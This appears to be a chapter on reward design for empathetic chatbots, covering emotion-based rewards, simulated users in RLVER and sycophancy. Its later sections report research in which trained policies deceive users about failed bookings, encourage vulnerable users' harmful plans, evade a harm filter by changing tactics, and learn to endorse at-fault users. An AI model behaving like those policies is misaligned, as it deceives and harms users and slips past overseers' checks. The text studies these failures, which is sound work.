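During training, the policy earns a point if the scorer prefers its reply to a reference reply that Gemini wrote and rated 3 out of 5. Like the capped reward in the story about Anna, this counters the pull towards extremes, because a reply that narrowly beats the reference earns as much as one that beats it easily. But it also means that an excellent reply earns no more than one that is slightly better than mediocre.

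The 32-billion-parameter version of the scorer picked the better of two replies 93.3 per cent of the time on conversations like its training data, but only 69 per cent of the time when another model, Kimi-K2, had written the replies. The scorer had to be right with the two replies in either order, so random guessing would succeed only a quarter of the time. The drop matters because a policy under training also writes replies unlike those the scorer learned from. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a very long prompt, got 92 per cent on the Kimi-K2 replies, but the developers decided against using it as the reward because thousands of calls with such a prompt would be too slow and expensive.

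The scorer writes out its reasoning before it chooses, and its developers found that it could be over-optimised too. They trained it with a reward that multiplied a score for the correct verdict by a score for the quality of the reasoning. When they rewarded the verdict alone, the reward soon levelled off and accuracy on held-out examples then fell. They attributed this to the model starting to rely on features of style. Grading the reasoning prevented this, but only for steps listed in advance.

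Echo-N1 has a second reward, for sounding human, and compares two versions of its scorer. One takes only the reply as input, and the other also takes the conversation. They scored 91 and 89 per cent on the ordinary test. On a set of strange outputs saved from earlier failed training runs, the version without context scored 91 per cent and the version with context only 31. But the version without context made the worse reward, because the policy learned to write natural-sounding sentences that did not follow from the conversation. Only the version with context was usable, so a test made from old failures is evidently a poor guide to new ones.

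What a person needs also changes within a conversation. The turn-by-turn rubrics of Huang and colleagues can allow for that, but PERM can't, because it trains only on replies to a user's first message. A changing rubric would suit the man at the wedding if, by the third turn, it favoured replies that raise the question of an apology. But a model has to infer from his messages when he is ready for that question, and if he keeps insisting that his sister was to blame, it may never infer that he is. Personalised rewards make this harder, since a scorer that correctly infers that he wants to be told he was right may rate a reply that says so as the best match.

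### The same moves again

As with the wedding stories, a scorer that grades one reply at a time misses repetition across replies. Ma and colleagues looked for such repetition by hand and found that 47 per cent of ChatGPT's replies first restated the user's emotion and then added some information or a hope. The same kind of raters had strongly preferred ChatGPT's replies to EmpRL's, but each rater was choosing between two replies to one message, so ChatGPT wasn't penalized for repeating a formula.

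Someone who talks to an agent every evening, by contrast, may notice its replies becoming repetitive. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, mentioned above for its list of empathic tactics, studies replies that repeat the previous reply's tactic, even when the wording is new. Counting repeated words, as Law and colleagues did, can't detect this kind of repetition. For example, "That sounds exhausting" and "What a draining week" share no words, but both interpret the person's feeling in the same way.

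Even a rubric that penalises clichés does little to stop a policy from repeating the same phrases across conversations. PERM's rubric for expression reserves its top mark for precise, evocative imagery, such as describing "the silence" rather than just "loneliness". A policy could learn to mention the silence to every lonely user, and a judging model that wasn't shown the other replies would rate each one as original.

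A reward can discourage such habits only if its input includes the agent's other replies. A developer could have a language model label the moves in each reply, then subtract a little from the reward for any move the agent made in its previous turn, and a little more for any that appears in most of its recent replies to other people. The penalty would have to be small, because a large one would train the agent to say something new even when the user needs to hear much the same thing again, as the woman whose mother died on Tuesday may on Thursday.

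## Rewarding the user's emotional reaction

An empathy scorer estimates how a reply will come across. A designer can avoid that estimate by scoring the user's response to the reply instead. If a woman says her mother died on Tuesday, the agent replies "That's wonderful news!", and she responds with fury, the developer can tell without a rubric that the reply was bad. But a policy can raise this kind of score by any method that gets a cheerful response from her, whether or not it helps her.

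### Learning from recorded chats

In 2019 Jaques and colleagues put more than 40 small dialogue models online and, over several months, recorded 14,232 exchanges with users. They trained new bots on these recordings alone, so that they could check each bot before the public talked to it. Working from recordings also let them invent a reward afterwards and compute it from chats they already had. Their total reward had seven parts with roughly equal weights:

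- the sentiment of the user's message, from a model that predicts which of 64 emojis would go with it
- whether the user's most positive message came later than the most negative one
- the number of words the user typed
- the number of turns in the conversation, credited mainly to the last few replies
- laughter, counted as the number of times the user typed "ha"
- similarity in meaning between the user's message and the bot's reply
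- questions, with half a point for a question word and half for a question mark

The bots learned by Q-learning, which estimates how much reward will follow each word that the bot could write next:

Q(text so far, word) = reward + γ × max Q(text with that word added, next word)

The bot then favours the words with the highest estimates. The discount γ was 0.5 and each step was one word, so a reward that arrived ten words later counted for about a thousandth of its value. The method effectively trained the bots to please the user in the next message, even though one of the rewards was for long conversations.

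Recordings cover a tiny fraction of the sentences a bot could write. For all the others, the estimates are guesses, and taking the maximum selects the most optimistic one. A bot that learns only from recordings can't try the sentence on someone and find out that the guess was wrong. The plain version of the method ended up asking a question at every turn and always using all 30 tokens allowed, with phrases like "where did you say to me?". Jaques and colleagues reduced the problem by making five slightly different estimates each time and using the lowest, and by adding a KL penalty. With the penalty, the bots wrote plausible English.

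Ninety crowd workers then talked to the bots and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. Among bots trained on one reward each, the one trained on elicited sentiment got the highest total, 15.4 out of 35. The bot rewarded for questions got 14.7 and the one trained on users' votes got 13.0. Jaques and colleagues concluded that emotional signals are important cues for good conversation.

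All of these bots did worse than the model they started from. The follow-up study, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), reports a total of 18.6 for that model in an appendix.

### Happier users and lower ratings

The follow-up used 45,179 exchanges and 80 new raters, who talked to each bot for at least six turns. This time, Jaques and colleagues tested 30 candidate rewards before training. They computed each one for replies that users had voted up or down, and trained only on those that were higher for the upvoted replies. Conversation length failed this test, which makes sense because users may also keep typing when the bot has misunderstood them.

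Users reacted more positively to two bots trained with the KL penalty on the combined reward than to the original model. The same users rated the two bots much lower overall, with totals of 12.2 and 11.3 compared with 16.0 for the original. The largest drop was in diversity, from 4.1 to 2.7 and 2.3. Jaques and colleagues suggest that the bots had narrowed their output to the few kinds of conversation that earned high rewards in the recordings.

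They also trained a separate bot on each reward. The last column of the table combines the users' positive reactions, measured in standard deviations from the average.

| Reward | Quality (1 to 7) | Total (out of 35) | Positive reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of the user's message | 2.60 | 14.4 | 0.05 |
| User's laughter | 2.53 | 14.3 | 0.01 |
| Words shared with the user's message | 2.58 | 14.6 | −0.18 |
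| Questions | 2.43 | 14.1 | 0.09 |
| Sentiment of the bot's own text | 1.90 | 12.1 | 0.14 |
| Avoiding repetition | 2.48 | 15.5 | 0.05 |

Each total has a margin of error of about two points, so most of the differences mean little. Elicited sentiment came first for quality, but by only 0.02. The result for the bot rewarded for its own positive words is more informative. Users reacted to it more positively than to any other bot in the table but gave it the lowest ratings, so a developer who had only the reactions would have chosen the lowest-rated bot.

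One of the conversations printed in 2019 suggests how this can happen. A user opens with "hey, what's up?" and the bot gives the nonsensical answer that it is "so happy that you're not alone". The user politely replies, "oh thanks, that's very nice of you!" A sentiment score doesn't distinguish this politeness from pleasure.

The bots became more polite, cheerful and supportive under nearly every reward that depended on the user. Jaques and colleagues noticed this after training and wrote lists of polite, cheerful and supportive phrases to measure it. The bot trained to make people laugh was the most supportive and cheerful, and the one trained to make them write more became very polite without getting longer messages. The list of supportive phrases includes "you'll be fine", "it will get better" and "you're right", though a bot of this kind had no way of knowing whether these were true.

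### CheerBots and the pleasant emotions

A recorded chat contains the user's answer to only one reply, but a simulated user can answer several replies to the same message, which lets developers compare them. In *CheerBots*, Jhan, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained chatbots against a language model that had learned the user's role from the speakers' turns in EmpatheticDialogues, the collection of emotional conversations that EmpRL also used.

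A CheerBot first chooses an emotion for its reply and then retrieves or writes a reply that expresses it. Reinforcement learning changed only the choice of emotion. The reward, computed after up to three turns, was

R = V(speaker's last reaction) − V(speaker's opening message)

where V is the valence, or pleasantness, of the emotion that a classifier detects. "Afraid" has a valence of −0.12 and "joyful" 0.85. The formula appears to reward improvement, but the opening message is the same for every reply to it, so subtracting its valence shifts all the rewards by the same amount. The policy learns to move every speaker towards the most pleasant emotion it can, wherever they started.

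Before this training, the bot chose emotions fairly evenly. Afterwards it favoured a few, such as joyful, proud and caring, because these produced the largest rewards. Jhan and colleagues had expected this and count it as a success. They also measured how often the retrieval version could pick a human listener's actual reply out of 100 candidates. Accuracy fell from 65 per cent to 25 per cent with one algorithm and 21 per cent with another. They explain that the trained predictor selects emotions that raise the reward rather than ones that suit the conversation, so the human's reply is often no longer among the bot's options.

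In paired comparisons, students still preferred the trained retrieval bot's replies to those of the version without reinforcement learning, by 53 per cent to 28. They even preferred them to the human listener's replies, by 48 per cent to 33. However, each conversation they judged also showed the speaker's reaction to the reply, so a grateful reaction may have made the reply seem kinder.

In one printed example, a speaker felt unprepared for a job interview. The version without reinforcement learning asks what made them nervous, and the speaker replies that the interviewers asked questions the speaker had never thought of. The trained version suggests that the interview may have gone better than the speaker thought, and the speaker thanks it for the encouragement. The second reaction is more positive and earns more reward, but the first contains information a helper could use to prepare the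 speaker for the next interview.

### RLVER's simulated users

The simulated speaker in CheerBots had little personality and no aims. In RLVER, Wang and colleagues at the technology company Tencent gave their simulated users fuller personalities and aims of their own. A language model writes each persona from three lines of everyday chat and a few character traits, adding a name, a job, hobbies and a way of speaking. It then receives a topic and a hidden intention, and writes a background that covers what happened and when, who is in conflict with whom, and what the person has already tried. The background also states which kinds of reply will raise or lower the user's emotion.

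Each of the 500 training scenarios gives the user one of eight hidden intentions. In half of the scenarios, the user wants some form of comfort: to hear that they are not at fault (66 scenarios), to receive deep empathy (64), to have someone listen (63) or to be praised for what they did (57). In the other half, the user wants help with thinking: guidance towards self-reflection (66), a critical analysis of the problem (66), an explanation of why other people acted as they did (60) or advice that works (58).

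After each reply, the simulator writes what the reply was trying to convey, whether it fits the hidden intention, what the user thinks and what the user feels. Finally it gives a number from −10 to 10, which changes the emotion score:

new score = old score + change

The user says thank you and goodbye if the score reaches 100, and leaves if it falls to the bottom of the scale. The reward is the final score divided by 100. The policy never receives the hidden intention, which the simulator may hint at but not reveal.

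Suppose two simulated users send the message from the man at the wedding. One wants to hear that he was not at fault, and the other wants help reflecting on what he did. The candid reply would probably lower the reward with the first user and raise it with the second. The reward therefore encourages the policy to find out what each user wants, which is a real skill. But the policy gets no reward for telling the first user something he needs to know but doesn't want to hear, unless he comes to like it within the conversation.

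### Results on the Sentient Benchmark

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, and tested it on 100 new scenarios with the same eight intentions. This test, the Sentient Benchmark, is scored by the average final emotion. They also tested the model on ordinary chat, with simulated users who wanted to talk about an interest or mostly waited for the agent to lead. They presented the work, with the same main result, at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

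In the table, a conversation succeeds if the user's score reaches 100 and fails if it ends below 10. GPT-4o is there for comparison.

| Model | Support score | Support: succeeded / failed | Ordinary chat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 2% / 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, no written reasoning | 61.7 | 24% / 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO, written reasoning | 79.2 | 42% / 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, no written reasoning | 68.3 | 26% / 10% | 49.2 |
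| GRPO, written reasoning | 72.0 | 34% / 10% | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o | 79.9 | 51% / 4% | 80.9 |

The best version gained 66 points on support, nearly matching GPT-4o. It gained only 24 on ordinary chat, where it was 19 points behind GPT-4o and 30 per cent of its conversations still failed. So some of the improvement carried over to other conversations, but most was specific to the kind of scenario the model had practised. Its general abilities barely changed. For instance, its score on a mathematics test went from 77.8 to 76.6.

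The versions with written reasoning had to plan each reply in a separate passage first, and received no reward if they omitted it. The written reasoning helped with both algorithms and in both settings. According to Wang and colleagues, versions without it tended to settle on safe formulas such as "I'm here for you", while versions with it responded more to the particular situation. A language model graded the PPO versions on a scale of 1 to 5. It gave the version with reasoning its best marks for empathy and insight, but rated the version without reasoning higher for practical suggestions (3.77).

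Planning probably helps because the policy has to infer the hidden intention, and the passage gives it room to do so. The comparison between PPO and GRPO is less reliable. With reasoning, PPO beat GRPO by 79.2 to 72.0 on all 100 test scenarios, but GRPO reached 83.8 and PPO 79.7 on a sample of 30 that Wang and colleagues followed during training.

Both algorithms mostly learn from one number for the whole conversation, which *MICA* criticises as too coarse. If the second of eight replies offends the user and the next six make up for it, the final score is high and training may reinforce the offensive reply along with the rest. *MICA* gives each reply credit for its own effect and for the progress that follows it. On EMPA, a different benchmark with simulated users, this raised the score of the same Qwen2.5-7B from 15.7 to 58.2, while GRPO with one total per conversation reached only 28.2.

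### What "verifiable" means here

Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" in a weaker sense than in mathematics. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, simulates the user and scores each reply.

The design makes the score reproducible, at least if the simulator runs with the same settings, and the simulator's written thoughts are an advantage over a classifier that outputs 0.37 without explanation. But confirming that DeepSeek-V3 gave a reply 7 points doesn't establish that a person would have felt better. The written thoughts don't establish this either, since the model that made the judgement also wrote the justification.

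Wang and colleagues' second claim is that the reward resists reward hacking, meaning that a policy can't easily raise the score without improving its replies. Their reasons are that the simulator's reasoning can be inspected, its users want different things, and the trained models did not raise their scores by writing more. Their curves do show that the model trained by PPO with reasoning lengthened its replies only after its score had risen. This rules out length as the shortcut but is little evidence against flattery, since flattering replies can be short.

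The variety of users is a better defence, because a policy that praised everyone should do badly with the half who wanted help with thinking. Yet the use of praise and "deep empathy" rose sharply during training, while advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, and say that the reward stopped the policy from using advice as a low-effort shortcut. That description seems odd for users who came for advice. Perhaps a little well-timed advice was enough for them, since the emotional effect of advice did improve in the best version. But the "deep empathy" category also includes agreeing with the user's view, so its rise could reflect more understanding or more agreement.

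A second experiment suggests that the simulated users were fairly easy to please. Wang and colleagues built a stricter version that revealed less about itself and responded well only to replies that addressed its goal. They note that the standard version is more receptive and may respond positively to general encouragement even when a reply does not address its goal. The standard users' emotion rose after 52 per cent of a set of test replies, compared with 33 per cent for the stricter users.

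The best policy's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6 with the stricter users. Training against stricter users from the start did not help. With written reasoning, the resulting policy scored 66.4 on the standard benchmark and 44.7 on the strict one, and without reasoning it scored only 19.8 and 25.9. This is likely because, as Wang and colleagues also suggest, a weak model rarely pleases a strict user and so gets little signal about how to improve. Developers therefore have a practical reason to train against easily pleased users, even though their pleasure is the weakest evidence of a good reply.

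### The same simulated users in training and testing

The rise from 13.3 to 79.2 shows that the policy learned to please users played by DeepSeek-V3. By default, the same model played the users in training and testing, with the same prompts and eight intentions. The 100 test scenarios were new, so the policy had not simply memorised conversations. But if DeepSeek-V3 scores a certain kind of praise too highly, the policy earns extra reward for it in training and a higher score in the test.

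Wang and colleagues point out that the simulator's scores have correlated strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy in single replies. This is useful evidence that the score measures something real in ordinary conversations. The correlation may not hold after training, however, because training on the score rewards any reply that scores highly, including replies that the other measures would rate poorly. The next section covers audits and controlled variations of RLVER that test this more directly.

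*MICA* gives some idea of how far such gains transfer. Its Qwen2.5-7B gained 42.5 points on EMPA, the benchmark its training environment was built from, but only 1.3 on EQ-Bench and 2.7 on EmoBench, which don't use that simulator. Smaller gains are natural on these two tests, since they mostly measure whether a model understands emotions and the training was in conversation. Still, the EMPA score alone would greatly overstate what the model had learned about feelings.

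The same paper also has evidence, however, that the policy probably didn't just learn the quirks of the model that scored its replies during training. When the researchers replaced that model with either of two others, the final EMPA scores differed by at most 2.7 points. The three models gave different amounts of credit but mostly agreed on which way a reply had moved the user. They may still share some biases, which a policy could exploit whichever model gave the scores.

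### Why a pleased reaction is weak evidence of help

A better simulator would solve only part of the problem. Even if a simulated user reacted exactly as a real person would, the reward would still measure how people feel at the end of a short conversation. For someone with a conflict to settle, that feeling can be a poor measure of whether the conversation helped.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on what happens when a model tells people in a conflict that they were right. Some participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or did not. Others discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model set up to be sycophantic or not. The participants then rated the replies and said how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair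 the relationship, for example by apologising.

After one conversation, participants who received the sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated those replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

Rewarding emotional reactions would therefore reinforce the endorsing reply despite the harm it does. The reply would make the man at the wedding feel better, and his next message, his rating and his return the following evening would all count in its favour. The harm would be that he didn't call his sister, which no score computed from the conversation would include. Asking users how satisfied they were wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because the same reply that made them less likely to apologise also made them more satisfied.

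The experiments show that people tend to reward a policy that endorses them. They don't show that training on users' emotions makes a policy sycophantic, because they didn't involve such training. Soon after the exchange, participants reported what they were willing to do, and some of those who felt vindicated may have apologised later anyway.

A positive reaction is more informative when the user only wants to feel less alone for an evening. For the woman whose mother died on Tuesday, feeling a little better after the conversation may be most of what an agent can offer, and there is no quarrel in which it could take the wrong side. Even then, a good reply can lead to a sad answer. If the agent asks what her mother was like, she may cry while writing a long message about her, and a reward based on sentiment would penalize the question.

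## How these rewards teach manipulation and undeserved endorsement

Some people who describe a quarrel to a dialogue agent want to hear that they were right, whether or not they were. When the reward comes from users' reactions, a policy can please these people by endorsing them and staying candid with everyone else or, if it can't identify them, by endorsing everyone more often.

### What endorsement pays

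Suppose many men send the message from the man at the wedding. A quarter of them want to hear that they did nothing wrong, and the endorsing reply leaves their emotion score 30 points higher than the candid reply would. The others want help in thinking about what they did, and endorsement leaves them 5 points lower. (These numbers are invented.) If the policy endorses all of them, the average change is

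0.25 × 30 − 0.75 × 5 = 7.5 − 3.75 = +3.75 points

The policy gains by telling every man that he did nothing wrong, although three quarters would have been happier with the candid reply. If the policy could identify the quarter who want agreement, it would gain 7.5 points by endorsing only them. The table gives the average gain for other shares.

| Share who want agreement | Endorse everyone | Endorse only those who want it |
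|---|---|---|
| 2% | −4.3 | 0.6 |
| 12% | −0.8 | 3.6 |
| 25% | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 15 |

Endorsing everyone increases reward only if more than one man in seven wants agreement. Endorsing only the men who want it increases reward however few they are, because the policy loses nothing with the others. A policy that can recognise these men therefore learns to endorse them even if they are a tiny minority, but such a small minority has little influence on a policy that can't recognise them.

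The KL penalty limits how far training moves towards whichever strategy pays. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how agreement changes when a policy trains against a fixed reward. If the penalty is strong, the change in the rate of endorsement is roughly

change ≈ p(1 − p) × (r_e − r_o) / β

where p is the starting model's rate of endorsement, r_e is the average reward of its endorsing replies, r_o is the average reward of its other replies, and β is again the price of moving away from the starting model. If that model endorses the man 34 per cent of the time and β is 0.5, a gain of 3.75 points (0.0375 on a reward scale from 0 to 1) raises the rate by about 1.7 percentage points. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model endorses half the time, so training has most effect on quarrels where the model already gives both answers. With a weaker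 penalty, the average rewards no longer settle the direction. A few endorsing replies with very high rewards can then raise the rate of endorsement even if endorsing replies earn less on average.

The form of the feedback also matters, because with an emotion score one delighted user can outweigh several slightly disappointed ones. If the developer asked the men which reply they preferred and trained a reward model on their choices, each man would have one vote, and the candid reply would win by three to one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) analyses this difference for users whose wishes the model can't observe. Learning from choices typically gives less weight to strong likes and dislikes than averaging scores does. That would be an advantage for the men at the wedding, but it is a fault in the paper's own example, where it gives too little weight to a minority of low-income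 students who care a great deal about information on grants.

### Targeting vulnerable users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that a policy can learn to pick out the users who reward bad replies. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four settings:

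- **Therapy talk.** The user wants to do something harmful, such as drink or steal, and likes replies that support it. The policy learned to encourage the user and even to offer practical advice.
- **Booking.** The user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to carry on as if nothing had happened.
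- **Advice on an action.** The user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and gives higher ratings after going ahead. The policy learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- **Politics.** The user's question reveals an opinion. The policy learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

A second language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the policy trained on the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling habit writes that she might take medication from work and sell it. The trained policy calls the plan clever and explains how to keep anyone from noticing.

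In these first runs every user rewarded bad replies, so the result mostly confirms that safety training did not withstand the reward. Williams and colleagues got a more worrying result when they made only 2 per cent of the therapy users vulnerable in this way. Each conversation began with notes about the user, which described vulnerable users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The policy learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who read a hundred random conversations would find about two with vulnerable users.

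The policy didn't need a description of vulnerability to do this. In another version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The policy learned the harmful behaviour even faster. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. Any detail that correlates with the reward can serve as a cue, and an agent that remembers its users has many such details.

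In another version, half the users were vulnerable, but all users had the same kinds of opening message and no notes, so the policy could identify the vulnerable ones only from their later messages. It gave harmful replies in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and in 20 per cent of those with the others. This result connects targeting with a general rise in agreement, because the policy still partly targeted vulnerable users but also mistakenly gave harmful replies to people who had never rewarded them.

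### Remedies that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried to counter the effect of the ratings by adding published safety examples of good and bad replies to every round of training. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75 per cent of the training data. It did improve the policy's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests might have concluded that the remedy had worked.

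They also had GPT-4o-mini filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and in one version they used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version worked well in every setting. In therapy talk and politics, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the policy still learned from borderline ones that passed.

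In the booking setting, filtering changed the kind of deception. The policy stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they should go to New York in such weather. The filter rarely caught this, although its instructions explained that the user couldn't see the error and that hiding it was deceptive. The new behaviour is arguably worse, because a traveller will discover a missing ticket by the time they get to the airport but may never learn why the agent advised against the trip.

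Public tests did not detect the harmful behaviour even when these remedies were not used. The policy trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored the same as the starting model on sycophancy and toxicity, presumably because the test questions contained none of the cues that triggered its harmful replies.

Reading the policy's reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard either. When Williams and colleagues had a trained policy write out its reasons before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They had prompted it very forcefully to explain its motives, though, so the reasons may have little to do with how it chose its replies.

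All the users in these experiments were simulated, and some settings were deliberately artificial, such as a booking tool that always fails. Williams and colleagues set out to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. They argue that this is enough if a small minority of real users would reward such replies, which seems plausible for the therapy setting. The experiments don't show whether real users give cues as reliable as those in the notes.

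### Changing the share of agreement-seekers

Most developers of empathetic agents don't tell the policy what each user wants. RLVER, which uses a simulated user's final emotion score as the reward, deliberately hides the user's goal from the policy. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used this system to test what a policy learns when some users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The paper calls these users "validation-seeking", but "agreement-seekers" is clearer because they want endorsement. This group makes up 24.6 per cent of RLVER's user profiles and apparently consists of users who want to hear that they are not at fault and users who want praise.

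Zhang and colleagues set this share to 0, 12 or 50 per cent, or left it unchanged, and kept the rest of the training the same. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 100 steps, while a newer model, Qwen3.6, played the users. Because runs can differ by chance, they ran each setting three times, except the 12 per cent setting, which they ran once.

Zhang and colleagues changed GRPO in a way that may have affected the size of the result. They replaced the usual division by the standard deviation with a fixed scale, so a 30-point difference moved the policy six times as far as a 5-point difference. With the usual division, users would influence the policy more equally, and a minority of agreement-seekers might have less effect on it.

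Zhang and colleagues measured endorsement with 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The readers had found half of the posters at fault. The trained policy wrote one reply to each post, and two language models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4, judged whether the reply endorsed the poster. A kind reply did not count as an endorsement if it named any fault of the poster's.

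Two people labelled 150 of the replies to check the judges. They agreed on 132, and on those the two judges matched their label 97 and 96 per cent of the time. One of them also marked 52 replies as warm but clear about the poster's fault, and each judge mislabelled only seven of these as endorsements.

Before training, the model endorsed 34 per cent of at-fault posters, as judged by Qwen3.6. The three runs without agreement-seekers ended at 34 to 36 per cent, so training for empathy alone did not raise endorsement. Every run with agreement-seekers ended higher. Endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 3.1 percentage points for each 10-point increase in the share of agreement-seekers, as judged by Qwen3.6, and by 4.4 points as judged by Gemma-4.

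That trend holds on average, but single runs vary widely. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, two runs at the default share raised endorsement by 13 and 6 points, and two at 50 per cent raised it by 11 and 21. A developer who trained once at each share could easily have misjudged which one raises endorsement more. Even the model trained at 12 per cent endorsed more than the starting model, although that share is below the break-even point in the invented payoff. The real payoff surely differs from one conversation to another, and in some of them endorsement may earn the higher reward at a much lower share.

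### Other explanations for the rise

Zhang and colleagues found that endorsement depended on the share of agreement-seekers even among versions at the same KL divergence from the starting model. They controlled for divergence because runs with more agreement-seekers also moved further from the starting model, so heavier training of any kind could have caused the rise in endorsement. In versions trained without agreement-seekers, endorsement changed by no more than 3 points, however far the model had drifted.

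The effect didn't require the emotion score either. In further runs, the reward was Qwen3.6's rating of the whole conversation from 1 to 10. Qwen3.6 wasn't told the user's goal or emotion score, and its instructions didn't mention agreement. Policies trained with 50 per cent agreement-seekers still endorsed at-fault posters who asked for honesty 13 points more than policies trained with none, compared with 17 points more when the emotion score was the reward. Qwen3.6 could still read the user's messages, and its ratings correlated with the emotion scores at 0.76. A quality rating that looks neutral can therefore introduce the same bias if pleased users make a conversation look good.

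The size of the effect depends on which model judges it. With GLM-4-9B, a third and more lenient judge, endorsement rose by only 1.1 points for each 10-point increase in the share of agreement-seekers when posters asked for honesty. Zhang and colleagues also trained a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, with 50 per cent agreement-seekers, and its endorsement rose by 18 to 22 points when posters made the same request. But endorsement also rose by 6 points in one Llama run without any agreement-seekers, so the users' goals can't account for the whole increase.

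In the training conversations, endorsement of simulated users who wanted reflection or analysis rose from 71 to 92 per cent, though their goals gave the policy no reason to agree with them. The opening messages predicted the user's goal with a balanced accuracy of only 0.63. In the invented payoff, endorsement would still have a higher expected reward than candour with a signal this weak. If a policy guessed right for 63 per cent of the men in each group, a man who seemed not to want agreement would still have a 16 per cent chance of wanting it, which is above the one-in-seven threshold for endorsing him.

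The policy also rarely challenged the user in any of its four attempts at each conversation. If all four endorse the user, there is no candid reply that could earn a higher reward.

### Poorer judgement or a lower bar

A policy may endorse at-fault posters more often because it has become worse at telling who was at fault, or because it endorses posters more readily despite judging fault as well as before. Zhang and colleagues separated these two causes with signal-detection theory, a method from the study of perception.

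The standard model assumes that every post gives the policy some impression of how blameless the poster is. These impressions follow a bell curve for at-fault posters and another of the same width, further up the scale, for everyone else. The policy endorses a poster whose impression lies above a fixed point, the criterion c. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ and measures discrimination. If H is the rate of endorsement for posters not at fault and F the rate for at-fault posters, then

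d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50 per cent at 0 and higher rates above it. The starting model endorsed 61 per cent of the posters who were not at fault and 34 per cent of those who were, so

d′ = z(0.61) − z(0.34) = 0.28 − (−0.41) = 0.69

and c is 0.07. The runs at the default share and at 50 per cent raised endorsement of at-fault posters by 13 points on average, to 47 per cent, for which z is −0.08. If d′ stays at 0.69, z(H) must be −0.08 + 0.69 = 0.61, which corresponds to 73 per cent. The criterion falls to about −0.27. If the policy had instead gone on endorsing 61 per cent of the posters not at fault, d′ would have dropped to 0.36, about half its old value.

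The actual results fit a lower criterion. In the runs at the default share, endorsement of posters who were not at fault rose to 67–78 per cent. The criterion, c, fell by 0.46 in Qwen3.6's estimates and by 0.69 in Gemma-4's over a 50-point change in the share of agreement-seekers, while d′ rose slightly, by 0.12 and 0.06 respectively. Versions saved during training showed much the same pattern, though Gemma-4's estimates of d′ were noisier.

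An accuracy score would barely show this change. At the rates in the worked example, the number of posters endorsed rises from 170 to 235 of the 500 at fault, and from 305 to 365 of the 500 who are blameless. If endorsing blameless posters and withholding endorsement from those at fault both count as correct, accuracy falls only from 63.5 to 63 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a remedy should control how readily the policy endorses posters, since training left intact its ability to tell at-fault posters from blameless ones. They are right about the damage done by training, but the policy's d′ was low to begin with, at 0.69. A stricter policy with the same d′ that endorsed only 10 per cent of at-fault posters would endorse just 28 per cent of blameless ones. The low d′ may be partly due to the verdicts, which come from strangers who read only one side of each quarrel.

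### Asking for honesty

Asking for honesty reduced the rise in undeserved endorsement only slightly, if at all. Zhang and colleagues added requests such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly" to the posts. Across the six runs at the default share and at 50 per cent, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11.1 points with the request and 12.7 points without it. Measured with Gemma-4, the rises were 15.0 and 16.0 points. The request blocked an estimated 13 per cent of the rise, but results varied so much between posts that the true figure could be zero.

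Even before training, asking for honesty offered little protection. It lowered endorsement of at-fault posters by only 3.7 points according to one judge and 0.8 according to the other, and four other wordings of the request gave similar results. Training raised endorsement more for people who asked for reassurance, but the rise for those who asked for honesty was typically about three quarters as large. If the man at the wedding wrote that he wanted to know whether he had been unfair to his sister, a policy trained on other people's wish for comfort would still be more likely than before to tell him he had not.

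### When the policy knows the goal

In a further set of runs, Zhang and colleagues told the policy each user's goal during training, either in its instructions or in the user's first message. The policy then learned to target particular users, much as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. It endorsed at least 96 per cent of posters whose stated goal was to hear that they were right, whether or not they were at fault. When posters had other goals, it endorsed those at fault 5 to 33 percentage points less often than the starting model did, depending on the run and the judge. Its endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty without stating a goal rose by only 3 to 4 points during training.

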